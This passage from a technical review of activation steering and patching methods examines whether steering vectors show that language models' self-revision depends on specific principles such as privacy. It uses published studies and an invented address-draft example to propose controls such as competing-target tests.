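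Injection is better evidence because it shows that adding the shift to a model's activations can make the model write less toxic text. But the model is completing a sentence and has no draft to correct, so the experiment reproduces the outcome of a revision without testing whether the shift can make a model revise. The injection might also work simply because language models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text. A vector that represents "this text is inoffensive" could therefore lead to an inoffensive completion, whether or not revision prompts rely on that vector.

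The comparison with prompting is biased toward the vectors, because Lee and colleagues report each vector's strongest effect across all the layers and strengths they tried, while each prompt had fixed wording. They used random vectors as a baseline for the alignment but not for the injection, so we don't know how much injecting a random vector of the same size would have changed toxicity.

They also didn't remove any component of the activations during a real revision. To show that the shift drives the revision, they would have to remove the component along it while the model revises under the detoxifying prompt, and find that the toxic language stays. Without that test, we can't tell whether the prompt works through the shift or changes the model's choice of words by another route, with the shift as a by-product. Both accounts predict the alignment and are compatible with a successful injection.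 The experiments support the claim that such a direction can produce non-toxic text, but they don't show whether moral self-correction ordinarily depends on it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives an example of an effect with more than one sufficient cause. Tsui placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The 14 models tested were on average 64.5% less successful at recovering from the error when it was their own. In two model families, steering at a single token and layer along the difference between the two conditions made models correct their own errors. Appending the word "Wait" also worked, reducing the gap by 89.3% through a nearly independent pathway. A researcher who found just the steering direction might have mistaken it for the only mechanism of self-correction.

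### Steering moral foundations

Yu and colleagues come closer to steering individual principles. They worked with 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and the five values of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each value, they wrote or collected about 200 scenarios that violate it. They computed a vector for the value by taking the average activation for these scenarios and subtracting the average for scenarios that only break a social convention. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −0.2 to +0.2 times the typical activation length, while the model answered a moral questionnaire.

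Ratings changed roughly linearly with steering strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and value, but the size of the effect varied considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the slope was 1.42, so the maximum strength of 0.2 would move a rating by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In Mistral-7B-Instruct the slope was 2.62, so the same strength would move a rating by about half a point.

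They also steered with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each value, they chose the ten features most similar to the original vector and steered along their sum. The slope was steeper than with the original vector in 17 of 20 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features changed the ratings for authority and loyalty, on which the original vector had little effect. But they lowered this model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 points, while the original vector lowered it by at most 0.6 over the same range.

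A vector that makes a model rate privacy as more important on a questionnaire might not make it delete an address when revising its answer. Yu and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about such transfer. Steering from authority towards care usually moved scores on a separate values questionnaire in the expected direction, but it moved the model's stated political position as expected in only 4 of the 14 models.

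### Steering reflection

Other researchers have steered the tendency to reconsider without involving a principle. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models mathematics problems with faulty reasoning from another source, followed by a single word. With words such as "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B solved 40% of the problems on average and Gemma3-4B solved 59%. With words such as "Answer", which prompt an immediate result, they solved 5% and 15%.

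The researchers took the difference between the activations at these words as a reflection vector and added it once, at one layer. This generally raised accuracy after "Answer", but never as high as an explicit cue did. Subtracting the vector after "Wait" lowered accuracy by a larger amount. Chang and colleagues infer that stopping reflection is easier than starting it, but the drop could also come from damage to the model's arithmetic. A random vector of the same length would be the natural check. They also count a response as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it, which gives longer responses more chances to be marked correct.

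Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, built their vector by comparing a model's activations just before the word "wait" in its own reasoning with activations at the same kind of token, often a full stop, where no reflection followed. They then scaled up the component of the activations that already lay along the vector, rather than adding a fixed amount. On the benchmark MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of its answers. Length alone does not explain the gain, since forcing the model to continue after "wait" produced even longer answers but only 46.0% accuracy. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, suppressing the component shortened answers by about a third and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

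Like the critique vector of Phan and colleagues, these vectors may make a model more likely to notice a problem without representing what kind of problem it is. If the model removed the home address when steered with one of them, it might have reconsidered the draft for any reason, not necessarily because of the cited principle.

### Steering factual correction

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, studied cases where a model knows about an error but lets it pass. For example, a user might ask for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, although he won the prize for other work. The eight models corrected most such errors when the false claims appeared on their own. When the researchers embedded the same claims in routine tasks, with instructions to avoid unrequested comments, the models went along with 19–90% of the errors they had corrected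 before.

The steering vector is the average activation for the claim alone minus the average for the claim inside a task. In 134 cases where Qwen3.5-9B had gone along with the error, adding the vector at each new token raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. With an explicit instruction to check facts, the rate was 20.5%. In a separate comparison, a random direction gave 10% and the learned one 50%, so most of the effect depends on the direction. Steering also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 77.6% to 61.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction rate rose from 39.6% to 53.7%, and MMLU-Pro accuracy rose as well.

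This is the closest published parallel to a model that recognises the exposed address but keeps it because the user asked for contact details. It is still unclear what the vector represents. Only one of the two sets of prompts contains a task, so steering may make the model act as if it had no task and comment on the claim instead of completing the work. That would be a different mechanism from giving factual accuracy more weight. Chen and colleagues argue that the model registers the error in both conditions, because its activations at the false claim are almost identical. But the claim is worded identically in both conditions, so the similarity is weak evidence that the model recognised it as false.

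### Why strong steering can work when the natural signal is weak

A simplified calculation shows how a direction can be sufficient and still matter little in ordinary use. At the last layer, the log odds of two tokens depend on the dot product of the activation with a vector d, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the matrix A. If we ignore the rescaling that many models apply just before this step, adding a vector of length c along the unit direction v gives

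change in log odds = c (d·v)

If d·v is not zero, some positive or negative value of c will reverse the model's choice. As an invented example, suppose the model prefers "You can reach her at" to "You can reach her through" by 3 nats, and each unit along the privacy direction v moves the log odds 0.05 nats towards "through". If a privacy principle in the prompt ordinarily moves the activation 2 units along v, it contributes 0.1 nats, and the model still gives the address. Steering by 80 units contributes 4 nats, which is enough to make the model leave the address out. At earlier layers the log odds no longer change linearly with c, but a large enough push can still have an effect that the ordinary signal is too small to have.

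Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this gap in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They chose two settings where steering worked well: changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model, and translating English to Spanish in a Llama model. The baseline prompts contained the same ten examples as the correct prompts, but with the answers shuffled. As a reference, they copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the baseline run, at the chosen layer and every later one. This moved the log odds towards the right answer by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the effects of other interventions as a share of that effect.

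| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Four other directions at that usual size | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

At their usual size, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore did not recreate the state the model reaches when the prompt demonstrates the task correctly. In Qwen, three of the four other directions worked at least as well as the intended one, so the choice of direction made little difference there. The experiment covers only one layer and one token in each model, and the natural signal may be spread over several places. The models may still use these directions, but a strong steering effect is poor evidence that they do.

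Shih and colleagues also show a case where a model does use an edited value. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the internal encoding of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A similar test for privacy would change "private home" to "shop" in the model's encoding of the address. The model should then keep the address under the privacy principle but could still cut it under a brevity principle.

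Steering can also affect a model's choices more than the kind of prompt used to build the vector. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight models to choose an action for a character, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return, after an unrelated story about the character's past conduct. They built a vector from stories of good and neutral conduct. At 10% of the typical activation length, it increased moral choices more than a story of good conduct did in seven of the eight models, by up to 13.9 percentage points. In OLMo 2 7B, good and neutral stories produced detectably different activations (AUROC 0.68), but the good story moved choices by only 0.9 points, which is compatible with no effect. A privacy principle might similarly be detectable in the model's activations but have almost no influence on the revision.

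### Dose, coherence and the choice of layer

Most studies give the dose as a multiple of the vector or a fraction of the activation's length. A dose of 10% of that length may be large relative to a principle's usual effect, because the length reflects everything the model encodes at that token, and the principle may ordinarily change only a tiny part of it. A more informative measure is the length of the added vector divided by the typical change between runs with and without the principle. Researchers would then report the effect at a ratio of 1 as well as at the ratio that works best. La Cava and Tagarelli compared their 10% dose with adding stories of good conduct. In the models where extra stories kept adding to the effect, the dose was equivalent to about 1.5 to 8.7 additional stories, with a median of 2.8.

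*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. This result applies to tiny additions as much as to very large ones, so for judging steering, how far the steered activation lies from natural ones matters more than whether it matches one exactly.

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and degrades the model's performance if it is too strong. Researchers usually choose the strength by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Zhu and colleagues found that in one model accuracy peaked at a low strength and then declined. A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength and some changed in the opposite direction from the one intended.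 *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that return to the topic partway through a steered answer.

Coherence matters particularly when the outcome is a deletion, because an incoherent model will also leave out the address. The researcher should therefore check that the steered reply still helps the user contact the colleague and that the model still keeps a shop's address when the user needs it. A single automatic measure of coherence may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues prompted Zephyr-7B-alpha to be toxic, its fluency score fell from 8.98 to 5.79, but its perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, improved from 18.2 to 14.1. Their tables give both measures for the prompted revisions but not for the injections. La Cava and Tagarelli compared the effects of steering and random vectors on general benchmarks, and found that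 both lowered scores by about 1% on average.

Like the choice of dose, the choice of layer can inflate a result. For each model and value, Yu and colleagues selected the layer with the steepest response among those with a nearly linear response. Each of their 68 successes out of 70 therefore shows that at least one layer responded this way, which is little evidence about a typical layer. La Cava and Tagarelli chose the layer on one set of examples and measured the effect on another, so a layer that did well only by chance would not count as a finding. In seven of their eight models, they steered at a different layer from the one where good and neutral stories were easiest to tell apart, so a researcher who steers only where a privacy probe works best could miss the effect.

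The apparent size of a steering effect depends on whether it is measured in odds or probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, their vector multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points. If the model already removes the address almost every time, a privacy vector could likewise change the log odds of removal greatly while hardly changing the revisions.

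## Whether the effect belongs to the cited principle or to a more general disposition

Suppose a researcher adds a privacy vector while the model revises its draft, and the colleague's address disappears, whereas a random vector of the same length leaves it in place. The privacy vector may have made the model protect her privacy, but it may instead have removed the address by making the model more cautious, more inclined to refuse, or readier to change whatever it had written.

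Comparison with a random vector cannot show whether the effect comes from the cited principle or from a more general disposition. A vector built by comparing a privacy instruction with a neutral one reflects both which principle applies and that some principle applies at all. A random vector reflects neither, so a larger effect from the privacy vector shows only that at least one of them matters. Similarly, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found in two models and five traits that vectors pointing in clearly different directions changed behaviour in the same way, so behaviour alone could not show which concept a vector represented.

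### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun use a second learned vector as the control. The researcher chooses a competing target, builds a vector for it the same way, and scores every answer for both targets. Anything the two instructions share should affect both vectors alike, so subtracting one result from the other cancels it.

The two target theories are Kantian deontology, which holds that an act is right if it follows the right kind of rule, and act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does most for people's welfare. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, so the scores have to reflect an answer's reasons and not its verdict. For each theory, a judge model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score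 between 0 and 1. The same answer can score highly for both theories.

Let K(v) and U(v) be the average Kantian and utilitarian scores when the researcher steers with vector v. With a Kantian vector k and a utilitarian vector u, the specificities are:

Kantian specificity = K(k) − K(u)

utilitarian specificity = U(u) − U(k)

Xu and Sun report the average of the two figures. If the Kantian vector were better at prompting ethical talk of any kind, that would raise the first figure and lower the second, and averaging them would largely cancel this out.

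They also define the selectivity of a single vector or instruction as the change in the target's score minus the change in the competitor's score, both relative to the unsteered answer. The two vectors' average selectivity equals their average specificity, because the unsteered scores cancel. Selectivity therefore puts steering and prompting on the same scale.

A small study could easily miss a real difference, so Xu and Sun set a margin in advance of 1/12, or half a point on the six-point rubric, which they regard as the smallest useful gain. They classify a pair of vectors as below the margin only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is under 1/12 and a second statistical test gives the same result. Explicit instructions are the positive control. If telling the model to reason as a Kantian did not separate the scores, the scores could not be used to detect a specific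 vector either.

Utilitarian and deontological reasoning need separate scores here. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports a method that can shift three models between the two in whatever proportion the user chooses. Its main measures are shares, such as the probability that the next word after "From a" begins "utilitarianism" rather than "deontology". Two shares that sum to one cannot rise together, so these measures would miss an edit that strengthened both kinds of reasoning. The measures also depend on the theory's name, and the method selects some of the units it edits by how closely they match the model's output vector for that name. The edits may therefore change which theory the model names more than how it reasons, although Yuan and colleagues also report support from human raters.

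### Two theories, one effect

Xu and Sun built their vectors from 64 dilemmas and tested them on eight others, in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Instructions separated the theories sharply, with selectivities of 0.74 to 0.98, but the vectors did not. In each model, all six combinations of recipe and strength fell below the margin, and the highest upper limit was 0.05. Across a total of 32 dilemmas, the main vectors had an average specificity between 0.001 and 0.021.

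In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories. An instruction to use Kantian ethics moved the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector changed only a few words of the answer and left both scores at 0.83.

The judge is a weak point, since a second judge model's Kantian scores correlated with the first's at only 0.22 to 0.34. The second judge still classified every configuration it scored as the first did. The answers can also be compared without a judge, and at the lower strength the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 19–59% of cases.

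These results are less decisive than they look because the doses were small. The largest dose was between a sixth and a half of the natural difference between activations with and without the instruction. In one follow-up analysis, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12 in 14 of 15 cases, and vectors that hardly change the answer cannot differ much in how they change it. The runs at full natural size and at twice that size are more informative. In those runs, the pairs reached at most about a sixth of prompting's selectivity, although several intervals were too wide to classify. Two pairs passed the margin, both in OLMo, but in each pair both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it more.

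The geometry of the vectors explains much of this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a specific part d:

k = s + d and u = s − d

If two vectors are equally long and have cosine similarity c, the part specific to each makes up (1 − c)/2 of its squared length. The cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, which gives the 5–8% mentioned earlier. The shared part points in much the same direction as the shift caused by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It also has a cosine of about 0.7 with the part shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective, so much of it is not about ethics.

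For contrast, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way. The vectors' cosines were only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part made up 25–40% of the squared length. At twice their natural size, these vectors had a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin in all three models. The test can therefore recognise a specific vector.

Steering along only the specific part of the ethical vectors, at its natural size, recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. A random vector as long as the original framework vectors did the same, because a disturbance of that size lowers the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Stronger steering along the specific part recovered between a quarter and four tenths before coherence or factual accuracy fell too far. Comparable random vectors recovered at most an eighth, so the specific part carries some information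 about the choice of theory.

Xu and Sun also took the difference between a model's activations with and without the instruction on the same dilemma. Adding that difference worked no better, so averaging over dilemmas does not explain the limit. They infer that an instruction acts from its own tokens, which the model keeps attending to as it writes, and that no single position summarises it. A privacy vector that fails the test would therefore be poor evidence that the privacy principle has no specific effect, since the vectors in these experiments were not highly specific even when the instructions they were built from were.

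### Value conflicts along a shared axis

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, appear to have more success with individual values. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user wants to publish details of a friend's breakup and has the friend's permission, which sets privacy against autonomy. A judge model rates how well the response preserves each value on a scale from 0 to 100, and the outcome is the difference between the two scores.

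Their method gives each value i a number λᵢ, called a loading, on a direction a that all the values share. For an activation h, the predicted outcome of a conflict between values i and j is:

margin = (λᵢ − λⱼ)(a·h)

A positive margin favours value i. Because the loadings belong to individual values, not pairs, a researcher can learn them from some conflicts and use them to predict another. For example, they can predict privacy against honesty without labelled examples of that conflict if both values appear in other pairs.

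Across five models, these predictions for unseen pairs had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81. They used activations from the whole response, so they may partly reflect its wording. Che and Wu also made predictions from the last token of the prompt, using some labelled examples from the target pair. In three Qwen models, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a text classifier, so activations improve prediction even before the response begins.

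They then steered Qwen2.5-7B by setting its activations' component along a direction, once to a high positive value and once to a negative value of the same size. The swing is the difference in judge points between the two outcomes. Directions composed from other pairs gave a mean swing of 42.8 over eight conflicts, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to each pair's own labels and 3.2 for random directions.

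Results were weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as privacy and honesty or privacy and fairness. The judge found a clear winner in only 46% of the Qwen models' responses to these requests, compared with 81% for the other conflicts. Che and Wu also resampled the requests 100 times and checked whether the loadings put the two values in the same order as a direction fitted to that pair. Chance agreement would be 50%. The two orderings matched in 51–97% of resamples for honesty and privacy, depending on the model, and in 39–89% for fairness and privacy.

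### Whether the two studies conflict

The swing is a kind of selectivity because it compares two scores for the same response, so anything that raises both equally does not affect it. By that measure, Che and Wu's directions separate competing values, but Xu and Sun's vectors do not separate competing theories.

The difference probably comes from the competing values. Most of Che and Wu's steered conflicts set a protective value against helpfulness or autonomy, which a cautious model gives up. A direction for general caution would raise the privacy score and lower the autonomy score, which would produce a large swing without representing anything specific to privacy.

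Their own results fit this explanation. They steered each of ten kinds of conflict with directions fitted to the other nine, and 86% of the 90 combinations gave a swing of more than 10 points in the expected direction. A single shared direction gave an average swing of 52.1 points, about the same as the 50.4 points from directions fitted to each kind of conflict. So a direction for privacy over autonomy would easily beat a random vector but would probably fail a competing-target test against a direction for wellbeing over autonomy.

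The common factor seems to be broader than refusal. Removing a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations left most of the predictive signal intact. In three of the four models where Che and Wu could make the comparison, their method predicted outcomes better than the refusal direction did.

The studies are therefore compatible, since both suggest that steering can readily shift a model between broad kinds of response, such as protective or accommodating, but much less readily between responses of the same kind. This is an interpretation of studies that used different models, judges and doses. Che and Wu's doses were larger, at 30% of the activations' typical length, compared with 5–20% in Xu and Sun's main experiment. The steered pair closest to a conflict between protective values was honesty against wellbeing, and the effect was small. Neither study steered privacy against harmlessness,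 the comparison that matters most for the address.

### Changing the reason given for a refusal

Steering may also change the principle a model cites without changing what it does. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals on two grounds. A model might refuse to find a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and lives in the user's building. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate such pairs of requests from templates, on topics that included personal data, and to match each request with a similar one that calls for an ordinary answer. They kept only the 213 sets in which all six models they studied refused both requests in the pair and answered their matches.

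They built one direction for safety refusals and one for knowledge refusals, each by subtracting the activations for matched answerable requests from those for the refused requests. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. By the formula above, 10–15% of each direction's squared length was specific to that kind of refusal. A probe trained to detect safety refusals classified the knowledge cases with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on the safety cases. So high accuracy for a "safety" probe does not show that it detects safety in particular.

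Adding either full direction generally made the models refuse ordinary requests more often. Adding only the part specific to knowledge or to safety changed the explanation they gave. The knowledge part led them to mention missing or uncertain information, and the safety part led them to mention safety. Son and colleagues illustrate this with responses to one matched pair and do not count how often it happens.

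They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The two kinds of refusal separate along the knowledge-specific direction only in the last layers. The shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the safety side of the contrast promotes "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". However, a probe could tell the two kinds apart somewhat better than chance at every layer, so the order is not fully settled.

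If self-revision works in a similar way, a general disposition toward caution could lead a model to remove the address, and "privacy" could enter only in the wording of the critique. A researcher might then steer the critique from privacy to safety and find that the model removes the address either way. The steering would have changed the model's explanation without giving any evidence that the explanation affects the revision.

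### A readiness to change any answer

A vector might also affect how readily a model changes its answers, whether or not they are wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, studied this with multiple-choice questions. After the model answered, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee measured how often the model abandoned a right answer, which the paper calls caving, and how often it corrected a wrong one.

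Lee built a vector from the difference between cases where the model kept a right answer and cases where it caved. In Qwen3-4B, adding this vector cut caving from 6.1% to 0.0%, but it also cut correction of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. If the model is initially right about two thirds of the time, as it was on the MMLU benchmark, the vector saves about 4 right answers per 100 questions and prevents about 4 corrections. Accuracy did stay the same. The vector mostly made the model stick to its answers, but a researcher who measured only caving would have concluded that it acted specifically against sycophancy.

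Lee also tried removing the component that the vector shared with a similar direction for wrong answers, but the trade-off remained. This may be partly because the model had to answer immediately in the steering test, without reasoning. In separate tests without steering, allowing replies of 1,024 tokens instead of 96 raised correction from 12.3% to 43.2%, but caving only from 8.4% to 13.6%. A probe trained on corrections could predict caving when replies were short, but not when the model had enough tokens to reason. Lee did not steer Qwen3-4B with full replies, so we do not know whether the same vector would still suppress both correction and caving.

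A high cosine between two directions can be weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for caving and correction, but withdrew the result because the cosine was still between 0.6 and 0.9 with shuffled labels. It stayed high because the coordinates of activations are strongly correlated. Xu and Sun's claim is better supported because it also rests on the steered answers, and because their framework-specific component was much larger than it would be with shuffled labels.

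The corresponding control in self-revision is a draft that needs no correction. If a privacy vector makes the model rewrite harmless drafts as readily as the one with the address, the vector has made the model more likely to revise in general.

### The answer format as a rival explanation

In many steering experiments the model chooses among labelled options, and the vector may change which label the model prefers instead of its judgement. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this on NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors with these options labelled A, B and C, in that order, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that represents the letter should still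 favour C.

Averaged over four models, the vectors' effect depended mostly on the options' letters rather than their meaning. With the original labels, the vectors shifted the log-likelihood difference between the options by 4.63. After five different reassignments of the labels, the shift was still 3.00 to 4.13 when measured by the original letters, but −0.97 to 2.18 when measured by meaning. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the effect followed the meaning more closely, so the relative influence of letters and meaning depends on the task.

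The part of the vector most closely tied to the choice of letter made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% retained only 1.0%. Length is therefore a poor guide to influence, and the fact that only 5–8% of an ethical vector is specific to its theory would not by itself show that this part is unimportant. Xu and Sun's case also depends on the experiments in which they steered along that part alone.

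Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors on two Llama-2 models with multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. A refusal vector strongly increased the preference for the refusing option in multiple choice but did not increase refusal in free text. A sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free text. For the address draft, a researcher who measures only the log odds of "through" against "at" could mistake a preference for one word for a preference for privacy. Scoring complete revisions of drafts that word the disclosure in different ways reduces this risk.

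### Testing privacy against harmlessness

The first difficulty in applying the competing-target test to the address example is finding a good privacy vector. Wang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a single privacy direction learned from their template scenarios. On those templates, disclosures fell from 42.5% to 21.5%. On CONFAIDE, steering at half that strength raised them from 24.1% to 47.4%. They then added three directions together, one each for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of disclosure, and disclosures on CONFAIDE fell to 2.6%. Each direction alone raised them to between 53% and 63%.

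The sum of three fixed vectors is itself a single vector, so the experiment shows that some directions work far better than others, but not that privacy needs more than one. The result on CONFAIDE does not show that the sum is specific to privacy, because the compliance score there is almost exactly the share of responses without a disclosure, and a model that kept everything secret would also score well. The template scenarios are a better check, since half of them call for sharing. Compliance there rose from 57.5% to 90%, which blanket secrecy could not achieve. Even so, the experiment did not include a vector for a competing principle as a control.

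The address is a poor test item because both principles can justify removing it. Publishing where someone lives invades their privacy and could help a stalker. The test needs details that only one principle forbids. Suppose the model's draft also mentions that the colleague is getting divorced, which is private but not dangerous. Suppose it also advises the user to take twice the safe dose of a sedative for their nerves before calling, which only the principle against harm forbids. The draft could also give a café's address as a place to meet, which neither principle forbids.

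The researcher uses other drafts to build a privacy vector and a harmlessness vector, comparing each principle with the same neutral revision instruction. The model then revises the test draft under the neutral instruction with one vector added, and the researcher scores each revision for both principles. The table shows the share of revisions that leave out each item, using invented results.

| Condition | Divorce | Sedative advice | Café address |
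|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction, no vector | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Privacy instruction | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Harmlessness instruction | 25% | 95% | 5% |
| Privacy vector | 70% | 75% | 15% |
| Harmlessness vector | 65% | 80% | 15% |

The privacy vector raises removal of the divorce from 20% to 70%, but this alone doesn't show that the effect is specific to privacy, because the harmlessness vector raises it to 65%. The specificity for privacy is therefore 5 percentage points. For harmlessness it is also 5 points, the difference between 80% and 75%. The average of 5 is below Xu and Sun's margin, which corresponds to 8.3 points. The instructions have an average selectivity of 67.5 points, so it is possible to distinguish the two principles with these drafts and scores.

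The vectors can be declared interchangeable only if the upper confidence limit on the difference between their effects is below the margin, so an observed difference of five points would not be enough by itself. With 100 independent revisions per vector, that limit would be about 12 points and the result would be undetermined. With 1,000, it would be about 7 points. The revisions should also come from many different drafts, since a thousand revisions of one draft provide little evidence about any other.

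Che and Wu's data give some reason to expect that the positive control would work. They left the harmlessness and privacy pair out of their prediction results because the stated priority almost determined the outcome by itself, so the pair couldn't test their predictions. The same result suggests that instructions can separate the two principles clearly.

The café's address is a test for a general readiness to revise. In the invented results, the model removes the address slightly more often than usual under either vector, so this readiness would explain little of the vectors' effect on the other items. If the model removed the address 60% of the time, most of the apparent protection of privacy could be indiscriminate cutting.

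A vector that separates privacy from harmlessness could still represent tact, which would also lead a model to leave out the divorce. To rule this out, the researcher could add a vector for tact and a detail that is rude but not private, such as a joke about the user's own spelling. The test can rule out only the alternatives it includes, and a principle as broad as privacy may have several plausible ones.

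## Patching and ablation: whether the revision depends on the principle's representation

Even a privacy vector that passed the competing-target test would show only what an added signal can do. To test whether the ordinary revision of the address draft depends on the model's representation of the privacy principle, researchers have to replace or remove that representation while the model revises. No published study appears to have done this for a principle the model cites in its critique. The closest studies steer with vectors or change the instructions in the text, as *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* did with immoral instructions. But researchers have patched and ablated activations in related tasks, and much of their method also applies to self-revision.

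### Two runs that differ only in the principle

The researcher starts with two prompts that contain the same request, draft and instructions. In the donor run the principle is "The reply should respect people's privacy", and in the recipient run it is "The reply should respect British spelling". The choice of recipient principle largely determines what the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which patches models as they answer multiple-choice questions, makes the stronger claim that the comparison prompt defines the task. With the spelling principle, the patch could also transfer general caution. If the recipient principle were instead one against helping people track someone down, the patch would transfer less, but what it transferred would be more specific to privacy.

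*Weight Patching* (2026) warns that changing an instruction can also change the task. A spelling principle might turn the revision into proofreading, where the model corrects misspellings and copies everything else. A principle about tone would probably be a better match, because it can also lead the model to rewrite whole sentences.

The two runs must also end differently. If the model removes the address under both principles, a patch has no difference to transfer, and the privacy principle had no effect relative to the other. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models add citations to retrieved text, kept only examples where the two runs clearly favoured opposite next tokens. This makes effects easier to measure, but a test that selects examples this way cannot show how often the principle matters.

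Because the researcher copies each activation into the same position in the other run, the tokens must line up. The two example principles have the same number of words but may not split into the same number of tokens, so the wording may need adjusting. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, rephrased political statements in ways that changed their length, so they patched only the last token of the prompt. This restored the models' original opinions best in the middle and late layers. They point out that such patching identifies where a patch is enough to restore an answer, which is not necessarily where the difference arose.

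If the model writes its own critique in each run, the critiques will differ, and the researcher cannot separate the principle's effect through the critique's wording from its silent effect, which the wording does not carry. To isolate the silent effect, the researcher inserts the same critique into both runs. The critique should be vague, such as "The last paragraph could be better", because the model would probably obey a specific one, such as "Delete the address", under either principle. The activations at the critique's tokens still differ between the runs, because the model computes them after reading different principles. If the log odds of removing the address are the same in both runs, the principle has no silent effect with this critique, and patching is unnecessary.

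The written route needs no patching either, because the researcher can test it by swapping critiques between the runs.

### Where to patch and what to measure

The revision gives or withholds the address several sentences in, so the researcher also supplies the same opening in both runs, up to "You can reach her", and compares the scores for "through" and "at" as the next token. The table shows invented results for a 40-layer model. Each value is the share of the total effect that a patch from the privacy run recovers in the spelling run.

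| Tokens patched | Layer 3 | Layer 20 | Layer 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle | 95% | 30% | 0% |
| The critique | 1% | 40% | 2% |
| Last token before the revision | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| "her", just before the choice | 0% | 5% | 98% |

Patching is most informative at the middle layers. At layer 3, replacing the principle's activations is almost the same as replacing its text. At layer 38, the next word is nearly determined, so a patch at "her" copies the word from the donor run. By layer 20, some of the information about the principle has moved to the critique's tokens, so the model has combined the principle with a critique that never mentions it. An effect at the last token before the revision would suggest that the model had formed some plan before it started writing.

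Patching at the final position can also exaggerate the importance of the copied activations. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from many kinds of token in a model's written reasoning into the final position of another prompt. Every kind changed the output considerably, which the study attributes to the final position being the most sensitive to patching.

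As in steering experiments, the log odds of one word are too narrow a measure, so after finding a promising site the researcher should let the model write the whole revision. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) does this for instructions that a program can check were followed. It replaces the activations of all the prompt tokens at one layer, regenerates the full response and tests whether the response now follows the instruction. Since the patch covers only the prompt, it can restore what the model encoded while reading, but not what it works out while writing.

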